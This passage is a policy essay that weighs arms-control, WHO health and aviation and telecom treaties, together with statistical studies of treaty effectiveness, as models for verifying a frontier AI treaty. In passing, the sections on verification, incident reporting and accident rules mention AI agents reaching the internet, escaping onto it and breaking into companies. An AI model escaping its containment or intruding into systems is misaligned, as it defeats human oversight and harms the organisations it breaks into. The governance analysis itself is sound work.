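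In 2017 Russia vetoed the renewal of a joint UN and OPCW team that identified those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. The OPCW's members then voted 82 to 24 in June 2018 to let the organisation assign blame itself. Its investigators blamed the Syrian air force for several attacks, and in 2021 members suspended Syria's voting rights, the first time they had done so to any state. They could act because the chemical treaty allows decisions by a two-thirds majority when consensus fails. Under a unanimity rule, Russia could have blocked these decisions, so the voting rule may have mattered as much in this case as the inspectors did.

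Assad kept hidden chemical weapons even after Syria lost its vote at the OPCW in The Hague. Rebels overthrew him in December 2024, and the new government let inspectors into hidden sites. In May 2026 the OPCW announced that they had found dozens of chemical bombs and rockets. It restored Syria's rights in July, and the FCDO reports that 42 munitions were destroyed in August. In Libya, a new government declared hidden mustard gas shells in 2011. In both countries, most of the hidden stock came to light through a change of government. OPCW experts had noticed gaps in Syria's declaration years earlier, but they couldn't make Assad fill them.

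### How much the inspectors explain

The chemical treaty has the better record, but chemical weapons may also have been easier to give up. Armies had begun to lose interest in them before the treaty existed. The US Congress ordered the destruction of most of the American stock in 1985, and the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1990 to destroy most of theirs, so the OPCW deserves only part of the credit for the destruction of the 72,304 tonnes. A weapon's low value to armies doesn't guarantee compliance, though. Nixon's advisers saw little military use for biological weapons, but the Soviet Union still built a huge programme.

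Chemical weapons are also easier to detect than biological ones. An army needs tonnes of nerve agent, made in specialised plants from ingredients that suppliers can track. A biological programme can start from one vial and grow its stock in the same kind of tank that makes vaccines. The BWC Implementation Support Unit calls biological weapons relatively easy to develop, transfer and conceal. States may have created inspectors for chemical weapons partly because they expected inspection to work. If so, detectability helps explain both why the inspectorate exists and how well it has worked.

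Chemical and biological materials can both serve peaceful and military purposes, a problem known as dual use. Inspectors can check a chemical plant against a list, but finding anthrax in a laboratory does not show that the laboratory is making weapons, because developing a defence against anthrax also requires working with it.

Industry also influenced both outcomes. American chemical companies helped to design the inspections, let negotiators try them out in their plants and lobbied the Senate to ratify the treaty. They wanted to shed their association with poison gas and to avoid the treaty's restrictions on trade in listed chemicals with states that stay out. American drug companies opposed routine visits under the biological protocol because they feared exposing their trade secrets.

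We cannot separate these causes with only two treaties. The institution's own effect is clearest after an incident. It took 13 years to get an admission about Sverdlovsk, but in 2014 the OPCW confirmed chlorine attacks in Syria within months. This comparison somewhat overstates the OPCW's effect, since Syrian victims could talk to investigators and post videos, while Sverdlovsk was closed to foreigners.

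Because of the biological ban, no government openly claims a right to these weapons, and a scientist asked to make them knows that the work is illegal. But the ban could not assure the United States that the Soviet Union had stopped making them, and a government would want that kind of assurance before restraining its own AI companies. A frontier AI treaty modelled on the BWC would add little to the pledges that companies and governments have already made.

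### Large sites, small files

Frontier AI resembles chemistry in some respects. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips running for months, in buildings that use as much electricity as a town. Girish Sastry and colleagues, quoted by Scholefield and colleagues, describe computing power as "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable", a description that does not fit bacteria.

A finished model is much more like a microbe, because anyone who obtains its weights can copy them, and running the copy takes far fewer chips than training did. AI also changes faster than either field. OPCW members first amended the schedules in 2019, 22 years after the treaty entered into force, and that pace would be far too slow for AI.

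Neither treaty is an encouraging precedent for governments' willingness to give up something they value, because chemical and biological weapons, like landmines, were weapons their militaries could mostly do without. AI companies also have secrets at least as valuable as drug companies', though several already voluntarily let government institutes test their models.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes two things inspectors would have to check. The first is that developers have accurately declared how they use computing power, including which model they trained and how it scored in tests. The second is that nobody is using chips secretly, whether in a known data centre or a hidden one. The OPCW has the same two problems with declared and undeclared chemicals, and has done much better with the declared ones.

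| Task | OPCW | An AI body | Feasible now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations | Weapons, factories, listed chemicals | Data centres, training runs, test results | Yes, if governments make companies report |
| Routine checks | Plant visits and records | Chip logs, network traffic, power use, site visits | Partly |
| Hidden activity | Challenge inspections | Intelligence, whistleblowers, satellite images | Uncertain |
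| Technical analysis | Samples sent to approved laboratories | Tests of models | Yes, but the results are disputable |
| Investigations | Teams that confirm an attack and name the attacker | Access to logs, transcripts and staff | Yes, if states grant the access |

For routine checks, Baker and colleagues propose security features inside chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The sensors would show whether a data centre had done more computing than its owner declared. A cheat could probably get around all three until researchers solve a long list of problems. The study's other methods rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. These need little new technology, but nobody knows how well they would work against a government that chose loyal staff and trained them to lie.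 The study is a working paper without formal peer review, and its conclusion that states could eventually verify such rules is a forecast about research that has hardly begun.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, also find that many of the ideal tools don't exist yet. They argue that physical inspection of data centres can often take their place. Inspection is technically easier but politically harder, because a government that won't trust a sealed device on its chips may like a foreign inspector in the building even less. The chemical treaty's rules on covering sensitive equipment would help, but in an AI laboratory the sensitive object is often what the inspectors need to examine. Baker and colleagues suggest technology that could run a test without revealing the model. They also warn that careless verification could leak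 secrets or give too much power to whoever controls the monitoring.

The OPCW's advantage is greatest in technical analysis. A chemist can establish whether a sample contains sarin, and a second laboratory can confirm it. A model's test score is much easier to dispute. Baker and colleagues accept that even perfect proof of compliance with a technical rule would not show whether the rule controls the danger.

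Monitoring designed to catch months of undeclared training might well have missed a test at OpenAI in July 2026 that lasted days. Interviews or a whistleblower programme would have had a better chance of catching it, since staff had seen agents reach the internet in May. The methods that best suit this kind of incident also need the least research, so an AI body could begin with them while engineers work on the chips.

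Money is unlikely to be the main obstacle, because the OPCW's yearly budget is a small fraction of what one large AI data centre costs. Hiring inspectors may be harder, because the people who could inspect a frontier laboratory can earn far more by working in one.

Advocates more often compare AI with nuclear power and propose a version of the IAEA. Gabriel Accascina, a former United Nations development official, argues that the agency works inside the facilities that handle nuclear material, while the UN has no comparable presence where companies build frontier AI. He concedes that the United States and China seem unwilling to open their laboratories, but says the United States and the Soviet Union looked just as unwilling in 1953, four years before the agency began. The main objection is that nuclear inspectors account for uranium and plutonium, which nobody can copy. Tracking chips could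 partly make up for this, but only until someone copies the finished model. The nuclear powers also kept most of their own weapons work away from inspectors, whereas the OPCW inspects the United States, Russia and China under the same rules as everyone else.

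## Pandemic rules: amending the old regulations and adding a new agreement

Governments preparing for an outbreak, natural or deliberate, rely less on the Biological Weapons Convention than on the World Health Organization (WHO), a United Nations agency with more than 190 members. After COVID-19, those members disagreed about whether to amend the WHO's existing rules or write a new treaty. They did both, amending the International Health Regulations in June 2024 and adopting the Pandemic Agreement in May 2025. Mostly the same governments negotiated both texts over the same years, so the two routes can be compared more closely here than in the seed and landmine cases. The comparison is still imperfect, because negotiators could move a difficult subject from one text to the other.

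### From a hospital ward to a global alert

The Regulations date from 1951, when they replaced several older sanitary conventions. By the 1990s they covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever, so they did not apply to SARS, a new disease that spread in 2003. In 2005 members rewrote the Regulations to cover any event that could spread disease across borders, whatever its cause.

When a health ministry learns of a possible outbreak, such as several cases of an unknown pneumonia at a provincial hospital, it has 48 hours to assess whether the impact is serious, whether the event is unusual or unexpected, whether it could spread to other countries, and whether other countries might restrict travel or trade because of it. If at least two of these are true, the ministry must notify the WHO within 24 hours. For four diseases, including smallpox and SARS, it must report even a single case. The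 WHO can also act on news reports or tips from doctors and ask the government to confirm them. Its director-general, advised by a committee of experts, may then declare an international emergency and recommend non-binding measures.

The WHO learned of the first COVID-19 cluster, in Wuhan, from public sources on 31 December 2019 and had to ask China for details. It could not send investigators without China's consent. The Regulations therefore provide for reporting but very little verification.

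A duty to report AI incidents could copy this trigger by combining a short list of events that developers must always report with a few general questions for events nobody foresaw. The power to follow up unofficial reports would have helped only after Hugging Face disclosed its break-in, because the earlier warnings stayed inside OpenAI.

### Silence as consent

The WHO's constitution provides two ways to make binding rules. Under Article 19, the World Health Assembly, where every member has a vote, can adopt a treaty by a two-thirds majority. The treaty binds only the states that ratify it, so a government that does nothing is not bound.

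Under Article 21, the Assembly can adopt regulations by a simple majority. According to a European Union decision on the 2024 amendments, these regulations enter into force for every member except those that notify the director-general of a rejection or reservation in time. A government that does nothing is therefore bound. Lawyers call this opting out, as opposed to opting in, where a government is bound only if it accepts.

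Article 21 covers only five technical subjects: measures against the international spread of disease, names for diseases and causes of death, standards for diagnostic methods, standards for medicines in international trade, and the labelling of those medicines. The WHO has used Article 21 for only two sets of rules, the Regulations and a system for classifying diseases. Before the Pandemic Agreement, it had used Article 19 only once, for the tobacco convention of 2003.

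An opt-out procedure saves time only after governments agree on a text, and in the older cases it was slower than an opt-in treaty. The opt-out revision of the Regulations took twelve years. The Assembly asked for it in 1995 and adopted it in 2005, and it entered into force in 2007. The opt-in tobacco convention took less than six years, as the Assembly began work on it in 1999 and adopted it in 2003, and it had the 40 ratifications it needed by early 2005.

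### Two negotiations, one building

| | International Health Regulations | Pandemic Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| December 2021 | | Special session of the Assembly opens talks on a new instrument |
| January 2022 | United States proposes broad amendments | |
| May 2022 | Assembly shortens the timetable for later amendments and invites wider proposals | Talks continue |
| June 2024 | Assembly adopts the amendments by consensus | Talks miss their deadline and get another year |
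| May 2025 | | Assembly adopts the Agreement without its annex |
| September 2025 | Amendments enter into force | Talks on the annex continue |
| May 2026 | | Annex misses its deadline and gets another year |
| November 2026 | In force for most states | Ninth round on the annex ends without a text |

The United States offered its package of amendments in 2022 partly as an alternative to a treaty, which it openly opposed at the time. Other members then submitted more than 300 proposals. Many came from developing countries that wanted guarantees for the next pandemic after waiting months for vaccines while richer countries bought up the supply. The Assembly adopted a much smaller set of amendments on the last day of its 2024 meeting.

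The Agreement stalled that same week because developed and developing countries differed considerably over sharing pathogens, waiving patents, transferring technology, and monitoring disease in animals and the environment together with disease in people (NUS Centre for International Law, 2024). A year later, after negotiators had put off the worst of these disputes, a committee of the Assembly approved the Agreement by 124 votes to none, with 11 abstentions.

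The amendments entered into force 40 months after the call for wider proposals in May 2022. The Agreement will have taken at least 65 months by the time any state can sign it.

### The missing annex

The unfinished annex would regulate an exchange called pathogen access and benefit-sharing. A country that found a dangerous new virus would quickly share samples and the virus's genetic sequence, and companies that used them would provide benefits in return. Article 12 of the Agreement already sets out some of those benefits. In a pandemic emergency, participating manufacturers would give the WHO rapid access to a target of 20 per cent of the relevant vaccines, tests and treatments as they produced them. They would donate at least half of that share and provide the rest at affordable prices. They would also make yearly payments.

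Countries were arguing over who benefits from shared virus samples before COVID-19. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sending bird flu samples to the WHO's network after learning that a foreign company had used one to develop a vaccine that Indonesians might not be able to afford. In 2011 the World Health Assembly adopted a scheme for influenza under which companies sign contracts with the WHO and promise money or products in return for samples. These contracts bind the companies that sign them, although the scheme itself isn't a treaty.

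Extending that bargain to every dangerous pathogen has proved much harder. At the November 2026 talks, Algeria, speaking for the African states, called access and benefit-sharing "two inseparable pillars on an equal footing" (Cullinan, 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*). The African group wants samples and data to remain with the country or region that supplied them. A manufacturer would need one agreement with that supplier and another with the WHO on benefits.

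A supplying country's bargaining position depends on whether companies need its permission. Some negotiators hold that manufacturers can get a new virus's sequence without it, since scientists post sequences online within days. Pakistan replied that finding a sequence somewhere isn't the same as lawful and traceable access, and that countries will share quickly once they can see what they will get in return. Both points have some merit. A company can start designing a vaccine from a sequence, but a government that expects nothing in return may delay posting it, and a week's delay matters in an outbreak.

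Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, reports that negotiators in the September round were still discussing basic questions, including what counts as a pathogen with pandemic potential, which laboratories and databases would take part, and to whom an advisory group would report. He writes for the Third World Network, a campaign group sympathetic to developing countries, and found delegates calm and in no hurry.

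The November round ended on the 13th with talk of "significant progress" and a promise to finish by May 2027, according to Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026). Three more rounds are due between January and March. The Agreement has no signatures or ratifications yet because, according to the WHO's regional office for the Americas (PAHO), it opens for signature only after the Assembly adopts the annex. It then needs 60 ratifications to enter into force.

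### Dividing the subjects

The amended Regulations stay close to what health ministries already did. They add a higher level of alert, the pandemic emergency, for a communicable disease that spreads widely and disrupts societies. Each state must name an authority to coordinate its work under the Regulations. The WHO must help countries get vaccines and other products in an emergency, though governments' duties depend on their own laws and resources. A new committee of states parties will discuss how well states are carrying out the rules, but it can't penalise them. The United States and the European Union had wanted something stricter. Members also rejected an "early action alert" for events that fall short of an emergency. The warnings at OpenAI in May 2026 were roughly this kind of alert.

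The Agreement covers subjects the Regulations mostly left out: research, local manufacturing, technology transfer, supply chains, health workers, the animal origins of disease, and the exchange in the annex. Much of this lies outside the five subjects in Article 21, or near their limits. Members could have amended the Regulations to mention some of it, and did so for access to medical products. But the amended Regulations place most of the duties on access with the WHO, while the Agreement would place them mostly on governments.

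Negotiators kept the two texts compatible mainly by having the Agreement borrow from the Regulations. Early drafts of the Agreement included a separate procedure for declaring a pandemic, but the final text does not. It copies the Regulations' definitions, and a declaration under the Regulations will automatically trigger duties under the Agreement. Under the Agreement's relationship clause, parties should interpret the two texts as compatible. There are few contradictions for a judge to resolve compared with those between the biodiversity convention and the WTO's patent rules, which different ministries wrote in different cities.

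The Regulations and the Agreement still duplicate institutions. The Regulations have a committee of states parties, and the Agreement will have a conference of the parties with a subsidiary body that does similar work. Before the committee's first meeting in August 2026, Ramakrishnan and Gopakumar (2026) complained in *Draft ToR of IHR Implementation Committee Risks Compromising States Parties' Oversight* that its draft rules would weaken governments' control over the WHO's staff. Members will have to settle such questions separately under the Regulations and the Agreement.

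Countries disagreed about money in both negotiations. Developing countries asked for a new fund and got a "coordinating financial mechanism", which is supposed to help them find money in existing funds and attract more. The Agreement will use the same mechanism. This avoids a second secretariat, but the mechanism will answer to the Assembly for one text and to the conference of the parties for the other, which will have different members. Neither text obliges rich states to pay a fixed sum. According to a campaigners' statement in allAfrica, *We Applaud the Adoption of The Political Declaration*, the UN General Assembly adopted a declaration in the autumn of 2026, by 153 votes to 3, that put the yearly shortfall in preparedness spending at $15 billion.

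### Who opted out

The amendments became binding on more than 180 states on 19 September 2025. No opt-in treaty in this field has bound nearly as many states at once. Eleven states had rejected the amendments: Argentina, Austria, Brazil, Canada, the Czech Republic, Germany, Israel, Italy, the Netherlands, the Philippines and the United States.

Seven of the eleven said they needed their parliament's approval first and would withdraw the rejection once they had it. The 2022 changes had made such rejections more likely by cutting the time allowed for them from 18 months to 10. Those changes took effect on 31 May 2024, one day before the Assembly adopted the larger package, so the shorter deadline applied to it. New Zealand had rejected the shorter timetable in 2023 to give a new government time to study it, so its Ministry of Health could plan on the old 18 months for the main amendments. Canada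 has since accepted the main amendments, and they came into force there in May 2026, according to Rebel News' *WHO missed another deadline on its pandemic pathogen deal* (2026), which is hostile to the Agreement. Opting out let these governments keep their usual procedures without delaying other countries.

The Biden administration proposed amending the Regulations and endorsed the result, as *The United States Endorses Amendments to the International Health Regulations* (2024) records. When President Trump returned to office in January 2025, he decided to leave the WHO. On 18 July, a day before the deadline, his administration formally rejected the amendments in a joint statement by two cabinet members, published by HHS as *The United States Rejects Amendments to International Health Regulations* (2025). Without the rejection, the amendments would have bound the United States even outside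 the WHO, as the 2005 version still does by the same reasoning.

The Brussels Times' *USA rejects WHO amendments to combat pandemics* reports that the United States objected to the amendments as a violation of its sovereignty. The text of the amendments gives this objection little support. The South Centre (2025), an organisation of developing countries, points out that they give the WHO no new powers and that its recommendations remain optional. But a government that distrusts an organisation may reject even a mild rule from it.

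The withdrawal took effect on 22 January 2026. The United States had been the WHO's largest donor, and members cut the planned budget for 2026 and 2027 from $5.3 billion to $4.2 billion. The withdrawal also weakens the bargain over pathogens, since American companies would make many of the vaccines. The annex could still cover those companies if they chose to sign contracts with the WHO.

### Thirteen hours a day

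Between early 2022 and November 2026, governments held 13 formal rounds of talks on the Agreement, eight on the amendments and nine on the annex. Several rounds reconvened for a second session, and governments also met informally. For the session that began on 27 April 2026, the WHO (2026) scheduled five days of talks from 9 a.m. to 11 p.m., with an hour's break. Delegates could join online, but in Fiji those hours ran from 7 p.m. to 9 a.m. the next day. The session ended with members agreeing that they needed more time.

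A large country can send health experts, trade lawyers and patent specialists to separate meetings, but many small countries rely on one or two diplomats at their Geneva missions who cover health along with several other subjects. During the two negotiations, these diplomats had to follow two texts that kept changing. Nobody seems to have measured how much money this cost the small countries or how many meetings they missed.

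Small delegations coped largely by speaking through groups. In November, Algeria spoke for the African members of the WHO and three Arab states in Africa that belong to another WHO region, and Indonesia spoke for a cross-regional Group for Equity. Speaking as a group needs fewer staff and gives their statements more influence. The African group's model for the committee of states parties prevailed over the stricter American and European one, which doesn't fit easily with the theory that overlapping negotiations always favour the powerful. However, groups are slow to change their positions during late-night negotiations, and a country with unusual interests may find that nobody represents those interests.

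### What this does to the third and fourth premises

The third premise is that states can agree a new instrument in time and that the main states will join. Here the amendments look like a strong argument for repairing what exists, because they were agreed faster than the new agreement and reached nearly every state. But they passed in 2024 partly because governments expected to continue the fight over patents and pathogens in the negotiations on the new agreement. Without those negotiations, developing countries might have refused to accept the amendments.

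An opt-out rule is also least likely to bind the countries that matter most for frontier AI. It works on governments that have no strong opinion, and a country that hosts a leading developer will certainly have one. Such a rule might bind 180 states that have nothing to regulate. The United States took part in negotiating the WHO amendments from beginning to end, yet opted out of them ten months after the WHO sent them to governments.

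The Agreement shows the risk of postponing annexes. Adopting the main text in 2025 kept the effort going, but governments had agreed to the parts that required little of them and left the demanding part for later, as they often do with framework conventions. An AI treaty that left inspection to an annex, and could not open for signature without it, might be delayed just as long.

Countries where new viruses appear have something vaccine makers want, so they can hold out for better terms. Most countries without an AI developer have no comparable leverage over the United States and China. A frontier AI treaty might therefore avoid this deadlock and be agreed faster, but it would probably be less fair as a result.

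The WHO's experience is mildly encouraging on the fourth premise, whether specialisation is worth the added overlap. Two texts on one subject can fit together when the same organisation oversees both and the second uses the first one's definitions and alarm system. This arrangement took five years of negotiation and created a set of parallel committees. An AI treaty would start at a disadvantage because no existing body has an alarm system it could use.

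### Opt-out powers in aviation and telecommunications

The WHO has no good claim to oversee frontier AI safety. The Regulations define an event as a disease or "an occurrence that creates a potential for disease". Few governments would accept that the theft of a model able to design viruses meets this definition, though a lawyer might argue that it does. A test result or an agent's escape onto the internet has even less to do with public health.

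The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which has 193 members including the United States and China, has a stronger power than the WHO to make rules that bind states unless they opt out. Its council of 36 states adopts technical standards by a two-thirds vote, and they take effect unless a majority of all members disapproves. A state that can't or won't follow a standard must notify ICAO of the difference. The rules of the air allow no exceptions over the high seas.

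States mostly comply with ICAO's minimum standards because they need one another's airspace. Members have to recognise each other's aircraft and pilot certificates only when these meet the standards, so other countries may bar the airlines of a country that falls below them. The United States faced no comparable penalty for rejecting the health amendments. An opt-out rule for AI would need a similar penalty, perhaps reduced market access, though this would affect the two largest markets least.

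ICAO has authority over the safety of air navigation, so it could set rules for AI in cockpits and control towers but not for general-purpose models. Its accident rules are a better model for AI than its mandate. The country where a crash happens investigates it, and the countries that registered, operated, designed and built the aircraft may each send a representative. The investigation is meant to prevent future accidents, not to assign blame. Under a similar rule for AI, if a Chinese developer's agents broke into a company in Brazil, Brazil would lead the investigation and China could send a representative.

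The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is closer to AI in subject matter. Conferences held every three or four years revise its rules on radio frequencies, and a member that doesn't respond within 36 months of a revision taking effect has legally consented to it. This rule works relatively easily for radio because a country that ignores the shared plan disrupts its own broadcasts as well as its neighbours'.

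The ITU's attempt to update its other treaty, on international telecommunications, went badly. At a conference in Dubai in 2012, some governments wanted the revised text to touch on the internet. Of the 144 states entitled to sign, 89 did. The 55 that did not sign included the United States, Britain and most of the EU, and the 1988 version still applies to them. An ITU regulation on frontier AI would probably divide members along similar lines, because it would extend the agency's authority to private companies that American governments have tried to keep outside it.

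So no existing body has an opt-out power that fits frontier AI, but negotiators could write one into a new treaty. States would ratify the main duties in the ordinary way, while changes to technical annexes, such as the list of incidents that developers must report, would take effect unless a party objected. The main ship safety treaty uses a variant that takes account of unequal stakes. Amendments to its technical rules take effect unless a third of the parties object, or parties with half the world's merchant tonnage do. If an AI treaty counted computing power instead of tonnage, the United States might be able to block a change alone, which it could probably do in practice anyway.

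Even this would be too slow for updating compute thresholds, since amendments to the health rules now take a year to enter into force after the WHO notifies members. The parties would still have to leave the thresholds to a technical body.

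## What statistical studies show about treaties and overlapping organisations

The landmines ban, the health regulations and the other cases above are a few treaties out of thousands, and someone with a different view of frontier AI could have picked others. Statistical studies compare many treaties or organisations at once. They lose most of the detail of each case, but they can show whether successes like the ozone treaties are common.

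### 224 studies and 53 treaties

*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) examines whether treaties achieve their aims. In Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*, Hoffman explains that his team went through 24,096 records from 11 databases and found 224 quantitative studies of treaties between more than two countries. The team could combine the results of 82 studies, which supplied 199 estimates for 53 treaties.

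The studies measured things as different as trade flows and health, so the team put the results on one scale by converting each to a Z-statistic, the estimated effect divided by its standard error (a measure of the estimate's uncertainty). Treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. The team found no significant effect in the intended direction for treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security.

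*Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman's summary for policymakers, reports some strange individual results. It finds that the 1947 trade agreement had two of the largest intended effects on social outcomes, less child labour and easier migration to new member countries. It also finds that the Convention on the Rights of the Child had the most harmful effects of any treaty, including more child labour. Poirier and Hoffman's explanation, that repressive governments sign for the diplomatic credit, is close to Oona Hathaway's.

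That may be part of the explanation, but the finding of harm looks fragile. Nearly every country ratified the children's convention within a few years, so researchers had hardly any non-members to compare with members. One of the results suggesting harm was a drop in ratings based on Amnesty International's reports, and Fariss's work on human rights data gives good reason to think such ratings became stricter over time. Child labour tends to fall as countries get richer, which could explain some of the trade agreement's apparent success.

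The team also compared four kinds of treaty mechanism: complaints, oversight, transparency and enforcement. Outside trade and finance, only enforcement was associated with better results. Trade and finance treaties worked with or without it. Poirier, in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*, describes enforcement as a specific sanction or consequence that a court, committee or other legal authority can impose.

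This counts against an AI treaty that only collects reports, since reporting falls under oversight and transparency. But the results cover each mechanism separately and don't show what happens when a treaty combines several. An authority can't penalise a violation it doesn't know about, so a reporting duty might achieve little alone and still be necessary for enforcement. The definition of enforcement also matters, because the team's published plan, *International law’s effects on health and its social determinants*, counted "naming and shaming" as enforcement alongside fines and legal penalties. By that definition, some of the UN human rights committees' work would qualify.

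According to Poirier, smaller negotiations seemed to produce more effective treaties, with the best results when fewer than about five countries took part. He and Hoffman call the pattern only suggestive, but it fits the trade-off between breadth and depth, and the suggestion that an AI treaty could start with the United States and China.

One weakness of the method is that a Z-statistic mixes the size of an effect with the precision of the estimate. If a huge study finds that a treaty cut emissions by 1 per cent, with a standard error of 0.25 percentage points, the Z-statistic is 4. If a small study finds a cut of 20 per cent, with a standard error of 20 percentage points, it is only 1. For the same reason, the lack of a significant average effect doesn't show that most of these treaties did nothing. The synthesis also did not measure what treaties cost, so Poirier and Hoffman go beyond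 their data when they say that future treaties outside trade and finance are unlikely to be worth the effort without enforcement.

### States that would have complied anyway

Suppose 100 countries negotiate a treaty requiring safety tests for AI models, and only the 60 that already require such tests or are about to do so join. A year later, every party requires tests and no other country does. The treaty has changed nothing, but comparing parties with non-parties makes it look like a complete success. This is selection bias, which occurs when the countries that join differ from the rest in ways that also affect the outcome.

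In the Helsinki Protocol of 1985, European countries and Canada promised to cut sulphur emissions by 30 per cent. Evan Ringquist and Tatiana Kostadinova found in 2005 that the countries that ratified it cut their emissions substantially, but they found no effect of the protocol itself after accounting for which countries had chosen to ratify.

The best-known dispute about selection concerns Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding treaty. Governments that accept it promise not to restrict payments for imports and other current transactions. Beth Simmons found in 2000 that they mostly kept the promise, and concluded that the legal commitment constrained them. Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, objected that the conditions that led governments to sign might also explain why they complied, and that researchers can't observe all of those conditions. When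 she modelled the decision to sign together with later behaviour, most of the estimated effect disappeared. On her account, the article mainly sorted governments that were ready to comply from those that weren't.

Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can screen and constrain at the same time. They also argued that von Stein's model relied on strong statistical assumptions. When they matched governments that had signed with similar ones that had not, they found an effect close to the original. But matching can only use characteristics that researchers have measured, and von Stein was mainly worried about unmeasured ones. Neither side could settle the matter with these data.

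A treaty can be useful even if it only screens for states that already intend to comply. If China joined a demanding AI treaty, the United States would learn something about Chinese intentions, provided it could check what China did afterwards.

Selection could also explain one of the more surprising results in the Hoffman synthesis. Studies that measured effects from the date of signature found the largest effects, those that started from ratification found much smaller ones, and those that started from entry into force found none. Hoffman and his colleagues think that negotiations change how officials see a problem, and that this matters more than the later legal duty. That is possible, but governments may also sign after they have begun to change their policies.

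The finding on enforcement has the same problem, because a government accepts penalties more readily if it expects to comply. However, a reasonable theory supports the finding. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in 1996 that states comply with most treaties because most treaties ask for little more than what states would have done anyway. The more a treaty demands, the more a government can gain by cheating, and the stronger the penalties need to be. A treaty that could pause the training of a frontier model would demand a great deal, so on this theory it would need strong penalties.

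These doubts extend to trade treaties. In 2004 the economist Andrew Rose found little evidence that members of the world trade system traded more than non-members, after allowing for wealth, distance and similar factors. Later studies with different methods found large effects, mostly among industrialised countries.

### How to measure overlap

The fourth premise weighs the gains of a specialised AI body against the costs of overlap, so it helps to know how much overlap there is. Haftel and Lenz (2021), in *Measuring Institutional Overlap in Global Governance*, treat two organisations as overlapping only if they share both members and subjects. They calculate a score in three steps:

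- **Member overlap** = shared members ÷ (members of A + members of B − shared members)
- **Subject overlap** = shared subjects ÷ (subjects of A + subjects of B − shared subjects)
- **Score** = member overlap × subject overlap

The score runs from 0 to 1. In an invented example, an AI body has 20 members and 4 subjects, a cybercrime body has 60 members and 3 subjects, and a trade body has 160 members and 5 subjects.

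| Pair | They share | Member overlap | Subject overlap | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI and cybercrime | 16 members, 2 subjects | 16 ÷ 64 = 0.25 | 2 ÷ 5 = 0.40 | 0.10 |
| AI and trade | 20 members, 1 subject | 20 ÷ 160 = 0.125 | 1 ÷ 8 = 0.125 | 0.016 |
| Cybercrime and trade | 60 members, no subjects | 60 ÷ 160 = 0.375 | 0 | 0 |

A second version of the measure divides by one organisation's own totals, so the same overlap can give two organisations very different scores. The cybercrime body shares 16 of the AI body's 20 members and 2 of its 4 subjects, which gives 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40. The same calculation with the trade body gives 0.25, so the AI body's average is about 0.33. The trade body's average is about 0.01. A new, small organisation may therefore have to spend much of its time dealing with older ones that give it little attention.

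Haftel and Lenz applied the score to 76 of the most authoritative intergovernmental organisations, whose work they divided into 25 subjects. The average score for a pair of organisations doubled from about 0.01 in 1970 to about 0.02 in 2014. The averages are low because about 60 per cent of pairs do not overlap at all. Even among organisations that deal with trade, a field with a reputation for complexity, the average stayed near 0.015 because many of them are regional groups with separate members.

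Most of the increase came from existing organisations taking on new subjects. Average subject overlap rose from 0.10 to 0.18, while member overlap stayed at around 0.15. This weakens a common argument against a new AI institution. If governments leave AI to the human rights committees, the WTO, the WHO and the OECD, each will expand into the subject, and overlap will grow even without a new treaty. What matters for the fourth premise is how much more overlap a new treaty would add, which may well be small.

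The measure is crude, however. The highest score in the data, 0.978, belongs to the Universal Postal Union and the World Meteorological Organization in 1974. They shared almost all their members, and the subject categories were presumably too broad to distinguish mail from weather. The WTO and the World Intellectual Property Organization scored 0.544 in 2014, although they compete over patents. The score also does not measure whether two organisations' rules conflict, and the data exclude informal bodies and treaties with no organisation of their own.

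### When organisations defer

Organisations with overlapping mandates sometimes resolve the overlap by accepting one another's authority. Pratt (2018), in *Deference and Hierarchy in International Regime Complexes*, looked for this in more than 2,000 policy documents on counterterrorism, intellectual property and election monitoring. He graded references to other organisations from 1, for a passing mention, to 5, for explicit acceptance of another body's authority. In 2002, for example, the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum said that its members were implementing the Security Council's counterterrorism resolutions.

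Explicit deference was fairly rare. On average, an organisation deferred to a given other organisation in about 6 per cent of its documents each year. But organisations that deferred to each other were more likely to write rules on separate parts of the subject, and Pratt found that they also used deference to pool their resources. Organisations with weaker members tended to defer to organisations with more powerful members.

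Pratt's results don't establish whether organisations divide the work because they defer to each other, or find it easy to defer because they already do different things. An organisation also gives up very little by including a respectful sentence about another in a document. Still, overlap may become more orderly over time. In a conference paper, Elsig, Kim and colleagues argue that regime complexes become more hierarchical as the links between their institutions intensify. An AI body that included the United States and China could expect deference from many others, but one without them probably could not.

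Governments also choose between forums, and they don't always pick the one where they are most likely to win. Marc Busch argued in 2007 that a government with a trade complaint also considers the precedent a ruling would set. It may file under a regional agreement to limit the ruling's reach, or at the WTO to get a ruling it can use against other countries. In his two examples, Mexico took its complaint about American duties on brooms to a NAFTA panel, and the United States took its complaint about Canada's protection of its magazines to the WTO. These disputes illustrate the theory but can't show how often governments reason this way.

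### Does overlap make institutions weaker?

Pratt (2018), in the working paper *Race to the Bottom?*, argues that the effect of overlapping institutions on government policy depends on whether the institutions can replace one another. If they offer much the same thing, a government can choose the least demanding one, and governments on the whole change their policies less. If the institutions do different things, it is harder to avoid the more demanding ones, and Pratt expects governments to change their policies more.

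Development lending provides some evidence for the first half of this. Diego Hernandez studied 54 African countries from 1980 to 2013 and found that the World Bank attached fewer conditions to its loans when a country also received Chinese aid. China is a donor and not an overlapping organisation, but the bargaining is similar: a borrower with an alternative can refuse strict terms. (Fewer conditions aren't necessarily worse, since economists have criticised many of the Bank's conditions.)

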